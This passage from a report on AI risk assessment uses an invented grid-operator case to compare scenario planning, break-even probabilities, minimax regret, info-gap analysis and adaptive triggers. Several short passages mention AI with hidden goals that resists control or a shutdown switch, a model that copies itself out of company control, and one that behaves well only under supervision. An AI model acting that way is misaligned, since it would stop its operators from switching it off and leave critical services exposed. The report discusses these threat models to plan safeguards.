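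The government has since begun preparing for this kind of emergency. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about the summer's agent intrusions and said that £115 million would fund two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the capability to respond to AI agent incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In October the Cabinet Office named loss of control as a risk to essential services and warned that a major agent incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This strengthens the case for an acute entry, since the response team will need a scenario to train on.

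### Scenarios in the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice, scenarios are a step towards estimating a likelihood and cannot replace it. Measure 2.2, in Zacherl's edition, requires companies that sign the Code to develop "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. The companies decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

Writing the scenarios first makes sense, because an estimate is easier to check when readers know which path to harm the provider had in mind. But a provider could write one convenient scenario for loss of control, show that its safeguards would prevent that scenario, and rate the whole risk as low. A reviewer should therefore ask which scenarios the provider considered and rejected.

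### Testing a plan against five futures

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five exploratory futures for testing policies. They are built on six factors that are both important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and who can get access to it. The scenarios leave out any new government action so that policymakers can test their own ideas on them. The office says departments had already used an earlier set this way.

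Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how a department can test a plan against the scenarios. The department asks whether the plan would work in each scenario and where it would fail. It looks for changes that would help in several scenarios, separates those it can make itself from those that depend on others, and decides what to monitor to tell which future is approaching.

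The grid operator could test its main safety plan, which is to switch off the agent and return control to people. The results in the right-hand column are invented.

| Scenario for 2030 | Would the plan work? |
|---|---|
| Progress is slow, and law and safety concerns limit AI's autonomy | Yes, because controllers still run the grid regularly |
| Many countries and companies compete, and attackers outpace defenders | Only if intruders can't disable the switch |
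| AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved | Yes, if controllers keep practising |
| AI displaces many office workers and the UK depends more on the US | Perhaps not, because few trained controllers remain |
| AI outperforms experts, hides its goals and controls critical systems | Probably not, because the agent could resist or other systems could fail too |

A permanent team of trained controllers and a physical switch that no software can override both help in most of these futures. The operator can start on both without deciding which future is most likely.

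The last row is harder because a defence against an AI system with hidden goals might cost far more than a switch, and the table does not show whether the operator should pay for it. Someone still has to judge whether that future is likely enough to justify the expense, or use a decision rule that does not need probabilities.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a Canadian workshop about futures of this kind. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

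### How likelihood comes back in

The word "reasonable" implies a judgment about probability. To exclude "highly unlikely extremes", somebody has to decide what is highly unlikely, and the definition in the UK guide doesn't give a figure. If planners can't estimate the chance of a harm, they also can't tell whether it is too unlikely to include.

Scenario writers can easily misjudge severity. In 2009, the Federal Reserve tested banks against two recession scenarios. The harsher one assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year, which proved too mild within months, and the actual average was 9.3%. The banks survived, partly because the scenario was too pessimistic about the following year. Economists had decades of unemployment figures to work from, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

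The choice of scenario can also determine the score. Suppose the operator believes the agent has a 2% chance of causing a national blackout of any length within five years, and considers even a short blackout catastrophic. The matrix again multiplies severity by likelihood, and scores of 10 or more go to the board.

| Scenario | Chance in five years | Likelihood score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
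| A blackout of any length | 2% | 3 | 15 |
| A blackout longer than a day | 0.5% | 2 | 10 |
| A blackout longer than five days | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |

The longest blackout gets the lowest score because the severity scale stops at 5. An operator that chose the most frightening scenario, perhaps out of caution, would therefore prevent it from reaching the board. To avoid this, the operator can score the general event ("a blackout of any length") and use the longest blackout only to test its defences.

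### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding details to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to be true, but people often judge it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

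The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and a grid scenario can do the same for a blackout. "The agent causes a national blackout" sounds unlikely, but a story about a cold evening, a corrupted data feed and a tired controller sounds like something that could happen next winter. An assessor who reads the story first may give that one scenario a higher probability than the whole category of blackouts caused by the agent deserves.

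A scenario without details would be useless for testing, since a hospital can't check whether it has enough fuel for "a serious disruption". It is better for one group to estimate the likelihood of the general event before anyone reads the scenario, and for another group to write the scenario and run the exercise.

### The path that nobody wrote down

Each of the six factors in the Government Office for Science's scenarios has two extremes. The extremes alone give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and five scenarios can't represent them all. Many combinations would make no sense, but the real future could easily be one that the scenarios leave out.

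In the most alarming of those scenarios, AI systems that outperform experts from 2029 onwards have hidden goals and resist control. The agents behind the 2026 intrusions were much less capable and were mostly trying to complete tasks that people had given them, by means their operators had not expected. The AI Security Institute, which had helped to develop the scenarios, was one of the organisations taken by surprise.

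The best-known failure of this kind is the UK's pandemic planning. The 2017 national risk register included one scenario in which pandemic influenza killed up to 750,000 people and another in which a new infectious disease killed up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

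### Can planners ignore the path?

Defenders of scenarios reply that planners don't need to predict exactly how a harm will come about. Hospitals need backup power whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused the blackout. The UK government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and maintains stockpiles and response teams that are useful in any emergency.

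The agent intrusions partly support this. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Nobody would have had to foresee what the agents would do. But Narayan also said that the organisations the agents attacked had all met their countries' security standards, so meeting a general standard was not enough.

Generic plans also need testing, because an unrehearsed one may rely on an untested assumption that the consequences will be familiar. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026) found that central government did not fully know whether different sectors would respond to a solar storm with a specific plan or a generic one, and that there had been few simulation exercises.

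Sometimes the cause affects what people should do. The UK's influenza plans assumed that the government could not stop the virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths. They were much less useful for a disease that other countries contained for a time with testing and quarantine. Similarly, after a blackout, controllers need to know whether they can trust the software they use to restart the grid. If the agent caused the failure and is still running, it could cause another.

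The argument is also limited to harms that people can recover from. Generators and emergency shelters can limit the damage from a blackout, but no stockpile helps after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Planners have to prevent those harms, so they need to know something about how they could come about.

### A scenario entry for the grid agent

The operator could attach the following entry to its form. The exercise and results are invented, but the pass mark is Great Britain's real target for restoring power, which takes full effect at the end of 2026.

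| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On a cold January evening, a corrupted data feed leads the agent to run the grid with too little reserve. A large power station fails, and the whole network loses supply. |
| Why the safeguards fail | The automatic limits and the controllers' display use the same feed. |
| First day | Trains stop, mobile networks fail and water pressure drops. |
| Third day | Some hospitals run out of generator fuel. |
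| Pass mark | Restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. |
| Exercise | Controllers restart a simulated grid with the agent switched off. |
| Result | Fail: they restore only 40% in 24 hours, because their instructions rely on the agent's forecasts of demand. |
| Action | Write instructions that do not need the agent, give the display its own feed, and repeat the exercise within three months. |
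| Likelihood | 0.009 to 10% over five years for any national blackout that the agent causes. This scenario is only one of the paths. |

The operator also needs to agree with the government on who would do what. The UK government says that in a real national outage, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore power while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals, schools and other services. The exercise should include some people from those other departments, because a controller can't tell whether a hospital's fuel will last.

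The next exercise should use a different cause, such as a faulty software update that shuts the agent down without warning. If the controllers again get stuck because they have no demand forecast, the new instructions are worth having for both causes. If they get stuck for another reason, the exercise has revealed a weakness that the first scenario did not.

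## How can one decide while the probability stays unknown?

The grid operator learned what to fix from the blackout exercise, but it still has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and its estimate of the risk still ranges from 0.009% to 10%. It may not need a better estimate, because a decision often depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which can be easier to work out than the probability itself.

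### The break-even probability

Suppose the operator could spend £20 million on fast-starting backup power that would halve the chance of a blackout, and that a blackout would cost the country £40 billion. The purchase pays if the expected loss it prevents is larger than its price. If *p* is the five-year chance of a blackout without the measure, *r* is the share of that chance the measure removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost, the condition is *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or

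p > C / (r × L)

With the operator's figures, this is 20/(0.5 × 40,000) = 0.001, so the break-even probability is 0.1%.

An operator that has ticked any band except the lowest should therefore buy the backup power. But the lowest band, "below 0.2%", includes risks on both sides of 0.1%, so ticking it does not settle the choice. The backup power is worth its price at a risk of 0.15% but not at 0.05%.

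The other figures can be wrong too. If the backup power removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 0.5%. The break-even probability also depends on whose losses are counted. If the operator would pay only £1 billion of the £40 billion, and households and businesses the rest, its private break-even probability is 4%, forty times the figure for the country. An assessment for the public should count the full £40 billion. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same problem among AI developers, who bear the cost of slowing down or keeping emergency capacity ready while the benefits go to everyone.

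Break-even values also show when a disagreement about probability affects a decision. The two groups that Lohn compares put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. If they agree on the size of the loss and the effect of each measure, both should support any measure that breaks even below 0.1% and reject any that breaks even above 25%. Their estimates lead to different choices only for the measures in between.

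The method is much less useful for human extinction. If the operator valued each life at £2 million, the loss of eight billion lives would be £16 quadrillion, and a £20 million measure that halved the chance of extinction would break even if that chance were 1 in 400 million. Nobody can tell whether a real risk is above or below so low a probability, and almost any speculative danger would pass the test, as in Pascal's mugging.

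### Two rules for choosing among three options

The operator can also refuse to deploy the agent, but it would forgo savings of £300 million over five years. The table gives the expected cost of each option, in millions of pounds, for a 0.01% and a 2% chance of a blackout without backup power.

| Option | Cost at 0.01% | Cost at 2% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 4 | 800 | 500 |
| Deploy with backup power | 22 | 420 | 120 |
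| Do not deploy | 300 | 300 | 296 |

Under maximin, the operator compares the worst figure for each option (800, 420 and 300) and picks the least bad, so it does not deploy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, warns that such decisions are often too conservative.

Minimax regret selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the cheapest one at the actual level of risk. If the risk turns out to be 2%, not deploying the agent is cheapest at £300 million, and deploying it without backup power has a regret of £500 million. If the risk is 0.01%, not deploying has a regret of £296 million. Deploying with backup power is never the cheapest option in the table, but its greatest regret is only £120 million, so this rule selects it.

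*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy in a similar way. The researchers average over uncertain numbers within each model, as the operator does when calculating expected costs, and then compare policies across models whose probabilities nobody agrees on. The rule favoured faster emissions cuts.

Both rules are sensitive to the most extreme entry. If the operator raises the upper probability from 2% to anything above about 2.9%, it would also reject the agent under minimax regret. The operator's own interval goes up to 10%, so whoever sets the top of the range determines the decision. Under minimax regret, adding an option the operator would reject can also change the choice among the others. Suppose a fourth option costs £500 million at 0.01% and £50 million at 2%. The operator would reject it, but its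 presence raises the greatest regret of deploying with backup power to £370 million. Not deploying then becomes the minimax-regret choice, with a greatest regret of £296 million.

A safer approach is to work out the probabilities at which the cheapest option changes. Deploying alone is cheapest below 0.1%, deploying with backup power from 0.1 to 1.4%, and not deploying above 1.4%. An entry of "0.2 to 1%" or "5 to 25%" settles the choice because it falls within one of these ranges, while "below 0.2%" and "1 to 5%" each span two and leave the choice open. The operator still needs judgement, but only to place the risk in one of three ranges rather than to find a number.

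### Info-gap analysis

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for people who have an estimate but cannot say how wrong it might be. The analyst sets a requirement, then works out how far the true value could be from the estimate before each option fails to meet it. The most robust option is the one that can withstand the largest error.

Suppose the operator estimates the risk at 0.1% and wants an expected cost of no more than £300 million. Deploying without backup power meets this requirement until the risk reaches 0.75%, so the true risk can be up to 7.5 times the estimate. With backup power, it can be up to 14 times the estimate. The operator can work this out without setting an upper limit on the risk.

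A factor of 14 is reassuring only if the estimate is roughly right. The same option tolerates a factor of 140 if the starting estimate is 0.01%, but only 1.4 if it is 1%, and at 2% it fails even if the estimate is exact. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long objected that we learn little about severe uncertainty by searching around a poor estimate. His website has the slogan "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making" above *Review 2-2022* (2022), which discusses a chapter by Ben-Haim.

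An analyst can partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis from several starting estimates. With only one unknown, reporting the 1.4% at which the option fails is simpler, because that figure does not depend on the starting estimate. With several unknowns, the starting estimate can change which option looks most robust, so the objection is a strong reason to search the whole range instead.

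### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tests plans across the whole range of uncertainty. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems where people cannot agree on a forecast but may still agree on a plan. Analysts first list the available actions, the goals and the uncertainties, and build a model that connects them. They then simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. A computer searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. The analysts use these conditions to revise the plan, then run the simulations again.

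The grid operator could start with the plan to deploy with backup power, and count it as a failure if its expected cost is above £300 million. One uncertainty is the share of the agent's harmful instructions that are caused by a corrupted data feed. In the operator's event tree, if the other estimates hold, the plan fails once that share passes about 27%. One team of engineers estimated 44% and the other 3%, so their disagreement affects the decision.

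The operator can install the separate feeds without finding out which team is right. Even if one harmful instruction is certain to occur, the feeds keep the blackout risk to the 0.5% calculated earlier, or 0.25% with backup power. The expected cost is £120 million plus the price of the feeds, which is well within the limit.

The next round of simulations might show that the plan also fails when errors repeat. Three harmful instructions would raise the expected cost to about £320 million, so the operator needs a rule for switching the agent off before the third.

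### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan contains such rules from the start. It specifies what to do now, what to monitor, what value will trigger a change and what the change will be. For example, the operator could let the agent issue instructions under supervision, record each instruction that the limits or the controllers stop, and return control to people after the second stopped instruction.

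In the 2010s, simulations of the Colorado River showed the advantage of this approach. Keeping the existing rules worked badly in dry futures, while building every available water project was excessive in wet ones. Plans that added projects only when reservoirs or river flows fell below set levels were more balanced, although they still led to too little building in some of the driest futures.

Triggers also go off by mistake. Suppose the operator reviews the agent every month and each review has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm over five years is then 70%. If each one takes the agent out of use for a month and loses £5 million in savings, the expected cost over the five years is about £6 million. That is cheap compared with the backup power. But Mengesha warns that false alarms also damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while triggers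 that are too insensitive let harm accumulate unnoticed.

A trigger is useful only if there is a warning and enough time to act on it. The agent's first serious error could be the one that causes the blackout, and a model that behaves well under supervision may behave differently later. An adaptive plan therefore suits harms that build up through visible failures. The operator needs protection in place before a sudden and irreversible harm starts.

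### The Colorado River plan

The most thoroughly documented recent use of these methods is an official impact assessment that concerns the Colorado River rather than AI. The river supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. Officials expect a drier future but cannot give a reliable probability for how dry it will be. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), earlier probabilistic projections "did not convey the actual risks" and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought.

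The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the January draft, explains the method. Analysts combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures for each plan. They scored each plan by the percentage of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. That is slightly above the lowest level at which the lake's dam can generate electricity.

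An algorithm then looked for the measure of river flow that best separated success from failure. Under one plan, which tied releases from Lake Powell to recent flows, the lake was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over its driest decade. The driest decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Without a probability for any particular drought, officials could therefore expect the plan to fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

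No plan did best on every goal, because holding more water in the lakes means delivering less to farms and cities. In the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. The final assessment, published in July, proposed a ten-year framework under which officials would normally set new operating rules every two years. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, officials would have to consult on further action. This is weaker than an automatic cut, because the consultation could end without one.

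The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework on 21 August, after both lakes reached record lows in the preceding weeks. It is too early to know whether the framework will protect the lakes better than the old rules did. The case shows that a government can complete a major impact assessment without assigning probabilities to the main uncertainty, but not that the resulting decision was better.

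Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that these methods can repair broken conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public. The river case tempers that claim, because the seven US states that share the river took part in the process for years and still did not agree on long-term rules. Simulations can help people who disagree about the future, but much of this dispute was about who should receive less water.

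### Applications to AI

Few people have applied these methods to AI policy, and nobody seems to have published an analysis on the scale of the Colorado assessment. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, describes existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive". Participants in the British and Canadian exercises, for example, discussed a handful of futures instead of simulating hundreds.

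Mengesha makes the most direct case for using robust decision making in AI governance. Policies that depend on an accurate forecast tend to fail because people either cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much and are unprepared when it is wrong. AI developers already have one element of an adaptive plan, capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. But these thresholds are internal to each company and cover separate types of hazard. Mengesha finds no clear response for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, or for a cyber attack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

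Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts. If the grid operator's plan relied on the supplier to shut down the agent within an hour, and the supplier's plan allowed a day, both would learn of the mismatch before an emergency. Companies that failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met could forfeit a bond.

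This is a proposal, and Mengesha does not test it in simulated futures. The Bureau of Reclamation has a detailed model of the river and its dams, but no comparable model exists of how AI capabilities, companies, attackers and governments affect one another, so a full test would be difficult. Even the grid operator, which can simulate its network, would have to assume a range of behaviours for the agent.

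### Who chooses the futures?

An analyst who avoids assigning probabilities still has to decide which futures to include. When the Colorado draft came out, some experts complained that its flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. The July assessment included decades up to 42% drier than the driest on record. But the mix of futures still affects the result much as a prior would, because a plan's score is the percentage of futures in which it succeeds, and adding more dry futures lowers the score of a plan that fails in droughts.

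The Bureau of Reclamation says its scores are for ranking plans and do not predict success, and it covers the subject in a separate appendix, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). Using the scores only for ranking helps, but a different mix of futures could change the ranking too. The conditions under which a plan fails are more dependable, because a threshold of 11.9 million acre-feet stays roughly the same however many dry futures the analysts include. Similarly, the 27% threshold is more useful to the operator than a statement that the plan works in most futures.

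A commenter on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, another forum post, objected that the choice of worst cases is arbitrary. The author agreed that wildly unrealistic cases would be counterproductive, but replied that researchers have methods for finding relevant scenarios, though some judgement is unavoidable. That seems a fair defence for known dangers, but it does not cover the catastrophes that Carpenter and colleagues class as unimagined, which no simulation can include. The operator still needs its permanent team of trained controllers to deal with those.

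### What an ordinary assessor can afford

The Colorado draft contains more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, from electricity to fish. Defining the goals took three to six meetings for each subject. The Bureau of Reclamation ran six training webinars and built a public website where people could test their own plans. By November 2025, 791 people had registered. The bureau had been using these methods since 2012. A company assessing a single AI system could not do all this, and trying would be a poor use of money if the system only answered questions about bills.

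For a single decision, a spreadsheet may provide most of the benefit of a large simulation with much less work. The operator can use one to calculate its break-even values and find the 27% threshold. A large simulation becomes worthwhile when several uncertainties interact and the decision is hard to reverse.

The break-even values, the condition under which the plan fails and the trigger all fit on a form. The simulations behind them belong in an attachment. The operator's entry could look like this:

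| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Deploy; deploy with backup power; do not deploy |
| Where the cheapest option changes | 0.1% and 1.4% over five years |
| Estimated risk | 0.009 to 10%, which does not settle the choice |
| Known way for the plan to fail | A corrupted feed causes more than 27% of harmful instructions |
| Action before deployment | Install separate feeds and backup power |
| Trigger | Two harmful instructions, including any that the limits or controllers stop |
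| Response | Switch the agent off and return control to people |
| Next review | Before any change of model, and at least once a year |
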